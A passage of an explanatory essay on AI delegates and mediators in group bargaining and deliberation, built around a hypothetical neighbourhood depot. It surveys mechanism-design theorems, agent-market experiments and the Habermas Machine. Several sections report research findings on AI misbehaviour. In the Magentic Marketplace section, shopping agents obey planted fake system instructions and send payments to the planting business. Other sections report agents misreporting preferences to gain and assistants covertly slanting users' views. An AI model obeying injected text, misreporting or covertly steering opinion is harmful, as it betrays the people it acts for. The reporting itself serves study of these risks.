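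The simplest rule pays each household what it asked for. If everyone is honest, the claims total $510,000 and the developer accepts. But an honest household receives only enough to cover its harm, so it loses nothing if the deal fails, and asking for more can only help it. If every household adds 20 percent, the claims total $612,000, which is more than the depot is worth, and the developer leaves.

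A calculating delegate might inflate a claim by far more than 20 percent. Suppose a household with $2,000 of harm expects the other claims to total between $500,000 and $700,000, with every amount equally likely. If it claims $2,000 + x, the chance of a deal is (98,000 − x)/200,000, and its expected gain is x times that chance. The expected gain is highest when x = $49,000. Compared with an honest claim, this lowers the chance of a deal from 49 percent to 24.5 percent but raises the household's expected gain from zero to about $12,000.

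A common price removes most of this temptation, but the developer couldn't afford it. Like any flat payment, it would have to be $40,000 each, or $4 million in total. The developer could pay at most $600,000 / 100 = $6,000 each, and 20 households would refuse that. Some households could also still gain by exaggerating. If one of the five claims $41,000, the price rises by $1,000 for every household, including the one that inflated its claim.

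Clearing prices work well in ordinary markets because a seller who wants more than the going price can keep the goods and stay out, which a household by the gate cannot do.

Economists do have a fixed set of rules under which each person does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. It is called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, and it turns people's reports into a decision and payments. If the depot opens, each household receives the largest amount it could have claimed without stopping the deal, which is $600,000 minus everyone else's claims. For a household with $2,000 of harm, the other claims total $508,000, so it receives $92,000. For a household by the gate, the other claims total $470,000, so it receives $130,000. Each receives $90,000 more than its harm. Claiming more would not raise a household's payment, and claiming more than that payment would stop a deal worth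 $90,000 to the household.

The developer pays the total of the households' claims, $510,000, whatever it says the depot is worth, so it has no reason to lie either. But the households receive

$510,000 + 100 × $90,000 = $9,510,000

and the mechanism is $9 million short. Each household could have blocked the deal, so the mechanism pays each one the entire gain from it, although that gain exists only once.

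| How the club pays | Payment to a household with $2,000 of harm | Total for all households | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own claim, if all are honest | $2,000 | $510,000 | The depot opens, but each household would do better by lying |
| Own claim, if all add 20 percent | $2,400 | $612,000 | The developer leaves |
| One price that everyone accepts | $40,000 | $4,000,000 | The developer leaves |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | $92,000 | $9,510,000 | The depot opens if somebody else supplies $9 million |

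If everyone knew that no household's harm could exceed $40,000, the mechanism could reduce each payment without weakening the incentive to be honest. Every household would then receive $40,000, and the deficit would fall to $3.49 million.

Delegates that form coalitions quickly would make matters worse. Each household's payment rises when the others claim less, so the hundred delegates could agree to report no harm. The mechanism would then owe each household $600,000, or $60 million in total, and collect nothing from the developer.

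### Why cleverer bargaining does not help

The trouble at the depot does not come from a poor choice of rules. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that it arises even with one seller and one buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not to the other. If the possible values overlap, so that neither side can be sure a trade is worthwhile, no bargaining procedure can meet all of these conditions:

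- Each side does best by reporting honestly, if it expects the other to be honest.
- Each side, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as by walking away.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.

The proof covers every procedure, including ones nobody has invented, because of a result known as the revelation principle. In any bargaining game, a coordinator could ask both parties for their true values in confidence and then play each one's best strategy for them. Neither party could gain by lying to the coordinator, because that would mean its original strategy was not its best one. The proof therefore only has to consider procedures in which people report honestly. The coordinator does much the same job as an AI delegate and communicates at no cost, so faster or cheaper delegates cannot get around the theorem.

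Myerson and Satterthwaite work through a case in which the buyer's and seller's values for an object are each equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, say zero to $100,000. The best possible procedure then completes a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25,000. In one procedure that achieves this, both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the average. Each side shades its price in its own favor. A seller who values the object at $40,000 asks for $51,667 and a buyer who values it at $60,000 offers $48,333, so they don't trade and lose a $20,000 gain.

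Over the whole range, this procedure completes only 56 percent of the worthwhile trades. The trades it misses are the least valuable, so it still captures 84 percent of the possible gains. Completing every worthwhile trade would take an outside subsidy of about $16,700 per negotiation on average, which is as much as the trades are worth.

A loss of 16 percent is tolerable for two parties, but large groups fare much worse. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) examines yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. If people's values are private and independent of each other, the chance that the group reaches an efficient "yes" approaches zero as the group grows. The paper gives an example where this happens even though everybody knows that "yes" is the efficient answer.

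The depot shows why. In a very large neighbourhood, one household's claim hardly changes the chance that the depot opens. A household with $2,000 of harm can therefore claim $40,000 with little risk to the deal, and collect as much as a household by the gate. To keep the less affected households honest, the developer must pay them nearly as much as those by the gate, which brings the price back to $40,000 for everyone. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains that if the polluter holds the right instead, residents who must pay a factory to stop polluting understate their harm, each hoping the others will pay.

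*Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists results showing that in ordinary markets, by contrast, trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because each becomes easier to replace. At the depot, the developer cannot replace a household whose consent it needs.

These theorems assume that people pursue their own gain and judge it by the average outcome, and that an extra dollar is worth the same to them whether or not they trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014) found that two parties can sometimes trade efficiently if the last assumption does not hold. Real people may also be more honest than the theorems assume. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which people with private information agreed often and with little delay. Their habits, norms and conversations seemed to help. A delegate told to get the best price might drop those habits, and the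 theory would then fit bargaining between delegates better than it fits bargaining between people.

### What someone has to give up

A neighbourhood can let everybody keep a veto, so that nobody pays for anything they did not agree to, and accept that some good deals will fail. In a group of a hundred, nearly all the good deals may fail, so this option is much more attractive for two parties, or for five households and a developer.

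An outside subsidy would preserve both the veto and the deal. Spending millions to capture $90,000 makes little sense, although subsidies could work for small groups with a lot at stake. The funder would also have to choose which deals deserve the money, and would come to resemble a planner. Taxpayers who never agreed to the depot would pay for it.

People could also give up the right to refuse before they know how much they will want it. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe an earlier mechanism, by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, that is efficient, gives people reason to report their values honestly, and needs no subsidy. However, some people who already know their own values would expect to lose by taking part. A town could adopt such a rule years before any developer appeared, when nobody knew whose bedroom would face a depot's gate. Each household would have consented to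 the rule but could not refuse a particular depot.

Neeman proposes splitting the legal right. The factory may produce up to a fraction γ of its capacity without asking, but it needs the residents' agreement to produce more. Residents who might end up either paying or being paid have less reason to lie in one direction. In an example with fifteen residents, the split makes fully voluntary and efficient bargaining possible, but only if γ is between 0.531 and 0.538. No value of γ works if profits and harm respond a little differently to production.

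Where no such value exists, Neeman would let any party force the others into arbitration. He measures coercion by how much worse off a party expects to be than under its legal rights, and proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, the total coercion needed shrinks towards zero very quickly as the group grows. His formula for those rights sets γ at roughly the probability that the factory is worth more than the harm it does. If each household's harm were drawn independently in the depot's proportions, γ would be about 0.86, so the developer could run 86 percent of the lorries without asking anybody. The arbitrator would need little coercion because the households would already have lost most of their legal power to refuse.

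Krier suggests an "option fee", modelled on a Harberger tax, for people who name absurd prices. Under a Harberger tax, owners declare the value of their property and pay tax on that amount. Declaring too much raises their tax, and declaring too little is risky because, in the usual version, they must sell to anyone who offers the declared price.

Suppose the club pays each household its own claim and charges a percentage of the claim whether or not the depot opens. Each dollar added to a claim raises the payment by a dollar if the depot opens, but raises the fee either way. Ignoring the small effect of one claim on the chance that the depot opens, exaggeration stops being profitable when the fee rate equals that chance. If the chance is even, the fee must be 50 percent. An honest household by the gate that expects $40,000 of harm would then owe $20,000 and be worse off by that amount in either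 case. If the depot opened, the $40,000 payment would only offset the harm, and if it did not, the household would receive no payment.

Returning the money in equal shares would not fix this. The fees total $255,000, or $2,550 per household. Each of the 80 least affected households would gain $1,550, and each of the five by the gate would lose $17,450, before counting any noise. An annual charge on a standing claim could be far lower, because in most years no developer turns up. But Krier stresses that institutions such as the club can be voluntary, and the charge works only if households cannot avoid it, since a household facing this fee would do better to stay out of the club and hold out against the developer.

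His other safeguard has the same effect. Any coalition that vetoes a project would have to compensate the people who lose by the veto. If the five households by the gate blocked the depot, they might owe those people $90,000, or $18,000 per household. They could then block the depot only by paying an amount that depends on how much everyone else claims to lose.

The remaining possibility is to make less of the information private. If a trustworthy instrument could measure each household's harm, exaggeration would be pointless and the theorems would no longer apply. AI could help by combining noise readings, floor plans and sleep records. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that, in its model, indirect evidence can be enough to make bargaining in large groups efficient. When residents' harms are related, perhaps because they all depend on how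 toxic a chemical is, a mediator can judge each person's claim against everyone else's.

However, in the version of that model that earns the polluter the most, residents with high harm receive money only if every other resident also reports high harm. They agree because the payment in that rare event is so large that it covers their loss on average. The family by the gate would nearly always get the lorries and no money. The theory counts this as voluntary, but few families would see it that way.

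Measuring harm directly avoids such gambles, but the households lose privacy. They also lose some control, because whoever builds the instrument decides what counts as harm. Their bargaining position suffers too, since a developer who knew every household's true minimum could offer each one a dollar more, spend $510,100 and keep $89,900.

Delegates face a related conflict, because Krier wants them to be loyal advocates and the club needs them to be honest. A household would usually choose a delegate that skilfully exaggerated its minimum over one that reported it truthfully. The club could admit only delegates that an inspector had certified as honest, but this would give the inspector considerable power, and a household could still lie to its own delegate.

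### What AI agents do in markets

Most experiments with AI agents are more basic. They test whether the agents can find each other and complete a sensible trade. Imas and Krishnan asked whether AI agents would still need money. People use money because barter requires each party to want what the other has. An agent that could search everyone's needs at once might manage without money.

In Imas and Krishnan's experiment, each agent started with a different good and wanted one that another agent had. Each agent could take one action per round. Barter worked for very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half got what they wanted. A central planner improved the results only slightly. The agents could also issue IOUs, and in conversation they recognised that it would be sensible to use these as money, but they never did. When they were given an exchange with money, where they could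 post bids and offers, every agent succeeded, and the number of steps grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

Like Amazon's marketplace, the exchange is a hub that leaves decisions to its users. In a run with eight agents, it handled 23 incoming and 23 outgoing messages. The planner did poorly, but this is weak evidence against planning because it reflects how well one AI system solved one puzzle, and better models may solve it easily. The task also left out the depot's difficulties, since nobody had a reason to hide what they wanted and no trade harmed a bystander.

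In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a larger market with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors that offered particular items and features, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. Each customer's gain was the value of the order minus the price paid. An order was worth twice the average price of its items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. With a realistic search tool they did worse, but still better than buying the cheapest matching menu.

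When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, and some models did so every time. This tendency gave fast businesses an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slow ones.

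Some agents were easy to manipulate. The researchers gave certain businesses fake awards, fake reviews or text that looked like a system instruction to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all their payments to the business with the fake instructions.

Models have improved much since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do. They still show the opposite risk to the holdout problem. A delegate that takes the first acceptable offer makes deals easy to reach, but the developer's opening offer would settle most of the terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a similar finding from 2026, that AI agents were more eager than people to reach agreement, which raised efficiency and could increase inequality.

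Newer experiments come closer to the conditions at the depot. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market in which 100 agents buy and sell on their users' behalf for 30 simulated days. The base market runs on newer models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Researchers can change the model for just 20 of the agents, and can trace six types of safety failure to the transactions they affected. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lets self-interested agents write contracts with each other, which directly tests the idea that AI will make such agreements easy. The agents did poorly when the parties were in unequal positions, and the depot's neighbours are very unequal.

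*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the clearest case of the honesty problem. Simulated shopping agents with different tastes competed for ten headphone products, with one unit of each. A central mechanism assigned the products according to the preferences the agents reported. Compared with random assignment, it reduced the share of agents who ended up worse off than with no deal from 50.3 to 15.6 percent. But agents could gain by misreporting their preferences, and the paper warns designers not to assume that agents tell the truth.

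All this evidence comes from simulations, which can mislead. In *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), much of the success of a rule that seemed to protect buyers in one simulated market came from details of the software around the models. Changing the sellers' incentives also did not move their profits in a consistent direction, so it was unclear whether the sellers were responding to those incentives at all.

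### Frictions that carry information

Krier treats transaction costs as waste. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute blog, which published his essay, objected that some are useful because the effort of overcoming them shows what people want or can do. Employers used to be able to take a carefully tailored job application as a sign that the applicant was serious. Now that AI can produce hundreds, they learn little from each. The same reader thought AI interviewers might repair some of the damage.

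Shahidi and colleagues call the same problem congestion. Each applicant gains by sending more applications, but the extra applications together make it harder for employers to find the right person. The researchers expect platforms to bring back costs deliberately, for instance by charging for each post.

The planning officer needs some evidence of how strongly residents feel about noise from the depot. A resident who spends an evening at a planning meeting shows that the noise matters to her, but part of that evidence is lost if her AI delegate can file an objection in two seconds. Attendance is an unfair measure, though, because a nurse who works nights may suffer most from the noise and be at work during the meeting. Charging a fee or deposit to object would solve that problem but would favour the rich.

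Impatience is another useful friction. Shahidi and colleagues note that standard theories of bargaining assume people want to finish because their time is scarce. An AI agent could start negotiating a summer rental eighteen months ahead and keep dozens of talks going at once. In theory, parties often agree quickly because delay hurts them, so delegates that lose nothing by waiting might hold out longer. The delay would hurt the developer, who is paying interest on the land, more than the other side.

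Another reader of Krier's essay expected easier bargaining to create new bottlenecks as everyone tried to do more of it. A supplier may not find it worthwhile to negotiate with every customer's agent, even if it risks losing some customers to a competitor. The reader proposed that fairly large institutions bargain on behalf of many people. The bargaining club is a small institution of this kind. Its operator would hold the private minimum that each of the hundred households would accept, which is the information they most need to keep from the developer.

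## Group deliberation run by an AI mediator

A bargaining club asks each household for a price, whereas an AI mediator asks people for their reasons. The mediator can therefore uncover deals that nobody would find by adding up prices, such as sending lorries through the far entrance. The group usually keeps the formal power to decide, but the operator chooses how the mediator works, and people can only approve or reject what the mediator shows them.

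### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a group, typically of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
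2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the drafts that the members will see.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner, and the system repeats steps 2 to 5 with the criticisms added.

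Finally, the members choose between the first winner and the revised one. The whole cycle takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to each other directly.

The AI mediator therefore runs a simulated election before the real one. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this simulation did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. They give the Schulze method as an example of a suitable voting rule. Suppose, for example, that nine households are considering three drafts. Draft A opens the depot all night and pays the households well. Draft B pays less but bans lorries between midnight and five. Draft C keeps the depot out.

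| Number of households | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

The method compares the drafts in pairs. A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the majorities form a cycle. To break the cycle, the method also counts indirect wins, each of which is only as strong as its weakest step. A's indirect win over C, through B, has a strength of 6, which is more than the 5 votes in C's direct win over A. A's direct win over B also has a strength of 6, while B's indirect win over A, through C, has a strength of only 5, so A wins.

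The Schulze method suits a language model, which may produce many nearly identical drafts. If each household voted only for its favourite draft, A would win with four votes. Adding a near-copy of A could split those votes two and two, and B would win with three. Under the Schulze method, adding a near-copy that everybody ranks next to A cannot make B or C win instead.

Rankings also prevent one kind of exaggeration. Tessler and colleagues point out that if people scored the drafts instead, they could gain influence by overstating how much they liked or disliked each one. But a ranking, like a majority vote, does not measure how much each household has at stake. People can still misreport their order. If the three households that prefer B pretended to prefer C, then C would beat both other drafts by 5 votes to 4, and those three would get their second choice instead of their last. The Habermas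 Machine is built on the assumption that people are sincere, so it does not solve the honesty problem that defeated the bargaining club.

### What happened when people used it

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The groups still preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' averaged 105, but people endorsed the machine's more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's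 view.

The machine's 56 to 44 lead was over briefly trained amateurs, so it doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional mediator. The comparison also left out the criticism stage, which people seemed to value. In the main experiments, they preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 percent of the time. The machine's practical advantage is that it takes seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

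People also ended up less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. When members of other groups only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement did not change, so exposure to other views cannot explain the result. But the private mediation may matter more than the AI, because views converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

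To measure how much weight the machine gave minority opinions, the researchers used software that converts text into numbers and placed each statement on a line between the two sides. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29 percent, and the revised statements gave them 36 percent. But participants' own views shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. The five households by the gate might therefore get more weight in the statement than their share of the group, even as support for the depot grew.

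The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. None of these participants had to pay for the outcome or live with it. A household might endorse "quiet nights and fair compensation" in principle but reject every specific amount offered.

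In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide a donation budget among charities after five minutes of live chat, with $7,200 of real money at stake overall. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but most groups nearly agreed without one, which left little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, although members' shares of the conversation were no more equal with one than without.

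Other experiments suggest that AI helps groups share more information. Alsobay and Rothschild (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five a task in which members held different facts and had to pool them to choose well. Groups with an AI facilitator shared more facts and a wider range of them. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot added arguments that nobody had raised, and the discussion broadened even when participants knew the bot was an AI.

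Preparation may help too. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some people reflected on the issue with an AI before meeting their group. Their views changed no more in total than other people's, but more of the change came before the discussion. The discussion also brought the most extreme members of each group closer together. A household that had thought through its conditions might be harder to pressure in a meeting, although an AI that guides this thinking could also apply pressure.

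All these groups were much smaller than a town. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard to combine equal influence, mass participation and careful deliberation. Tessler and colleagues hope AI can make this easier, but they worry that a statement for a thousand people might be bland or rest on opinions the model invented. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every level.

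Who sits with whom would then matter a great deal. If each level followed its majority, a view could win with the support of six residents at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or only 216 people out of 1,000. The Habermas Machine looks for broader support than a bare majority, so the distortion might be smaller, but somebody would still have to decide whether the families by the gate sit together or apart.

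### Maps and slates instead of one statement

A mediator can map a group's disagreements instead of writing a single compromise statement. Polis, an online platform, lets people submit short statements and vote on other people's. It then groups participants who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which ones all of them support. This lets people see that a minority exists and what it objects to. Tessler and colleagues think the drawback is that Polis relies mainly on votes and makes little use of the reasons people give.

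Generative social choice, an approach from Fish and colleagues, produces a slate of several statements. According to *Habermolt* (2026), a paper about AI delegates that deliberate for absent people, the approach guarantees that the slate represents participants' opinions proportionally. For a slate of k statements, the guarantee covers any group that shares a view and makes up at least 1/k of the participants. If everyone in the group would rate some statement above a certain level, at least one of them must be assigned a statement from the slate that they also rate above that level.

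The length of the slate therefore determines how large a minority must be for the guarantee to cover it. With 100 households and five statements, a minority needs 20 households, so the guarantee doesn't cover the five by the gate. Covering them would require a slate of 20 statements, which few people would read. The guarantee also depends on predictions of how much each person would like each statement. The households must still choose what to do once they have the slate.

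### Where the operator has power

The operator first influences the deliberation by choosing the question. "What would make a night depot acceptable?" prompts people to name conditions and payments, but leaves little room for a household that doesn't want a depot on any terms. Asking "Should the lot stay empty?" would make it easier for that household to refuse. If the developer pays for the mediator, the developer will probably prefer the wording that assumes a depot.

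The order of votes can matter just as much. Take one household of each type from the table, so that the three rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Suppose the operator puts two drafts to a vote and then sets the winner against the remaining draft:

- If A meets B first, A wins, and C then beats A.
- If B meets C first, B wins, and A then beats B.
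- If C meets A first, C wins, and B then beats C.

The operator can make any draft win by keeping it out of the first vote, even though every household votes honestly and every vote is fair. Political scientists call this agenda power.

Under the Schulze method, people rank all the drafts at once, so the operator can no longer choose the order of the votes but can still choose which drafts to include. When all nine households rank every draft, A wins. If the operator leaves out B, which would have lost anyway, C beats A by 5 votes to 4, and the town no longer gets a depot even though nobody has changed their mind. A mediator that writes 32 drafts and shows people only a few of them makes this kind of choice every time.

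Mistakes in the predicted rankings can affect the list too. Tessler and colleagues warn that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They suggest showing people the predictions and letting them correct errors. A household should also be able to add its own draft to the final vote, so that its proposal can reach the vote regardless of how the model predicts others would rank it.

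An operator could also steer a group through the mediator's summaries. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts without changing their meaning. The models still slanted the posts, for example in favour of feminism and against atheism. The researchers then built a mathematical model of what happens when people read each other's opinions after such rewriting.

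Let 0 mean keeping the depot out and 1 mean welcoming it. In each round, a household's new opinion is λ times its original opinion plus (1 − λ) times the average opinion of its neighbours, as the AI presents it. The AI turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, which pulls it towards a position ν. If every household starts at x₀ and has the same λ, opinions settle at

x* = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m]

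Suppose all the households start undecided at 0.5, with λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 1. The AI's first summary shifts each opinion by 0.05, to 0.55. Each household then reads slightly slanted versions of its neighbours' views, moves a little, and writes something that the AI slants again. Opinion eventually settles at 0.64, nearly three times as far from the starting point as after the first summary. So far, this amplification has appeared only in equations and simulations. Capping the number of rounds would limit it, as would letting households read each other's original words.

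Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that an operator's instructions can slant an AI model's output. On the social network X, users can ask the AI model Grok to explain a post. When the researchers reproduced this feature with posts about abortion, Grok supplied supportive context more often for posts opposing abortion than for posts supporting abortion rights. They traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions to the model.

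Finally, the operator chooses the objective. Suppose 80 households rate a flat payment of $3,000 at 9 out of 10, and the other 20 rate it at 1. All 100 households rate payments based on each household's harm at 6. A mediator that maximises the average rating recommends the flat payment, which averages 7.4. One that maximises the lowest rating recommends payments based on harm. The choice is worth tens of thousands of dollars to the families by the gate, though either objective might sound neutral. Tessler and colleagues mention that they explored both kinds of objective in an earlier version of their system.

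### Could a mediator talk people round?

An operator might also use the mediator to change what people want. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against strong human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

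The AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In the charity experiment, some facilitators wrote more than 500 words in five minutes, while the three people together wrote about 100. A word limit for mediators would be easy to impose and might help, but a mediator as persuasive as a champion debater would still have a lot of influence in a residents' meeting.

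In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people an AI assistant for ordinary use. For some, the assistant secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and a broader index of attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation with other participants shifted support by 21 percentage points and the index by 0.36 standard deviations.

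One reason for the difference is that the secretly slanted assistant never mentioned basic income to 40 percent of the people who had it. This explains only part of the difference, because if the assistant affected only the other 60 percent, its effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. The assistant was supposed to mention the subject only in passing, and on average it did so in only a few conversations over the eight weeks.

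Neither protection applies to a mediator, because everyone has come to discuss the depot. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is a better guide. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave either a balanced account or a favourable one without disclosing the slant. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, almost half as much as the open argument about basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can evidently shift attitudes when the topic is certain to come up.

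In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of such persuasive power outside experiments. This is somewhat reassuring about elections, where people can ignore a chatbot, but less so about a consultation where the mediator writes the text that everyone discusses.

The experiment by Parisi and colleagues comes closest to a test of a biased mediator, although nobody had told its AI facilitators to favour any charity. Groups with one type of facilitator gave 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women than groups with no facilitator, and groups with another type gave 3.8 points less. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators kept repeating unusual proposals from participants, which made those proposals look like natural starting points. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the exact figures are uncertain. In a compensation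 fund of $510,000, a 5.5-point shift would move about $28,000.

Tessler and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 2024 and found no sign that groups moved in the direction the machine's statements leaned. That is reassuring about accidental bias, but neither experiment included a mediator with hidden instructions. To test this directly, researchers could use a design like the one proposed for planning officers, giving similar groups mediators with opposite hidden instructions and measuring how far apart the groups' decisions ended up and how many participants noticed.

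### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics object to the mediator's goal even if nobody abuses the system. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion rather than its goal. A system that searches for the most popular wording may skip the part where people demand reasons from each other and decide for themselves. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of goal, training data and voting rule all reflect a disputable view of what deliberation is for.

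In the depot case, nearly everyone could endorse the statement "Residents support growth that respects the neighbourhood" because it leaves out that five families would lose their sleep. The council would then have a document showing agreement on the very point in dispute.

Tessler and colleagues reasonably reply that by common ground they mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, which need not be their deepest beliefs. A group statement can therefore record that the residents agree about payment but disagree about lorries after midnight. The residents would then know what to negotiate next, and a minority could endorse the statement without giving anything up. The researchers also stress that the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise or reject.

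The reply shows that a mediator can help people deliberate without forcing them to agree. But the Habermas Machine selects statements by predicted endorsement, so a vague, agreeable statement may win over a candid account of the dispute. The critics are therefore right about the incentive to be vague, even if they are too pessimistic about the tool. The problem is worst when an official treats the winning statement as the residents' consent, and much smaller when the residents use the statement to prepare for a negotiation or a vote.

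Zaghouani proposes requiring every statement to include a line listing the conflicts that remain. Participants could also trace each clause to the comments behind it and challenge clauses that misrepresent them. The system would check whether a comment had any influence by removing it and rewriting the text. If the text did not change, the participant who made the comment would know that the mediator had collected it without using it. People would keep a veto over the final text. The design still needs testing, and the repeated rewriting could be expensive in a large group.

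A blog post from Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation loses some of the trust and empathy that people build face to face. Neighbours who have to live beside the depot for twenty years may need that trust more than a well-written statement.

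### What governments do with the results

The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and the future of citizen participation*, a 2026 review carried out with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, examines 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. It groups them into nine types. The most common are virtual assistants, translation and "sense-making", in which software sorts and summarises large numbers of comments. Others include moderation and facilitation. According to a summary by the Ukrainian institute UkrINTEI, governments mostly use these tools in pilots or case by case.

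Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) reports that an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse written responses to a 2024 consultation in Cambridge, England. It also reports that more than 18,000 people took part in a national consultation on Polis in Finland that year. A tool used in Derry is closer to the Habermas Machine. It helps human facilitators find common ground in a community dialogue, according to People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation*.

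These figures measure hours saved and people reached. Bertelsmann Stiftung's announcement does not give the number of cases in which the result bound a government, and the most common tools are all used before anyone makes a decision. The foundation says the purpose is to help governments listen without replacing democratic judgement. The Good Lobby complains in *How is AI enabling citizen participation in government* (2026) that EU consultations often lack any guarantee that the public's answers will affect a decision.

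A council could therefore run a good deliberation with all 100 households and still need only its own agreement and the developer's to open the depot. This prevents a biased mediator from deciding the matter alone, but it also leaves the households unable to block the depot. To give them that power, the council would have to commit itself before the deliberation started, for instance by promising not to approve any depot the households voted down. The mediator's operator would then have much more reason to care which drafts reached the ballot.

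## AI delegates that act for absent people

AI mediators make deliberation easier to run, but participants still have to read drafts, write criticisms and come back for the next round. A resident might do this once for the depot. She probably won't also do it for the school's admission rules, the bus timetable and the service charge in her building, so she has no say in most of the decisions that affect her. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a possible remedy, a digital proxy that knows its user's political preferences, follows every issue on the ballot and votes on the user's behalf.

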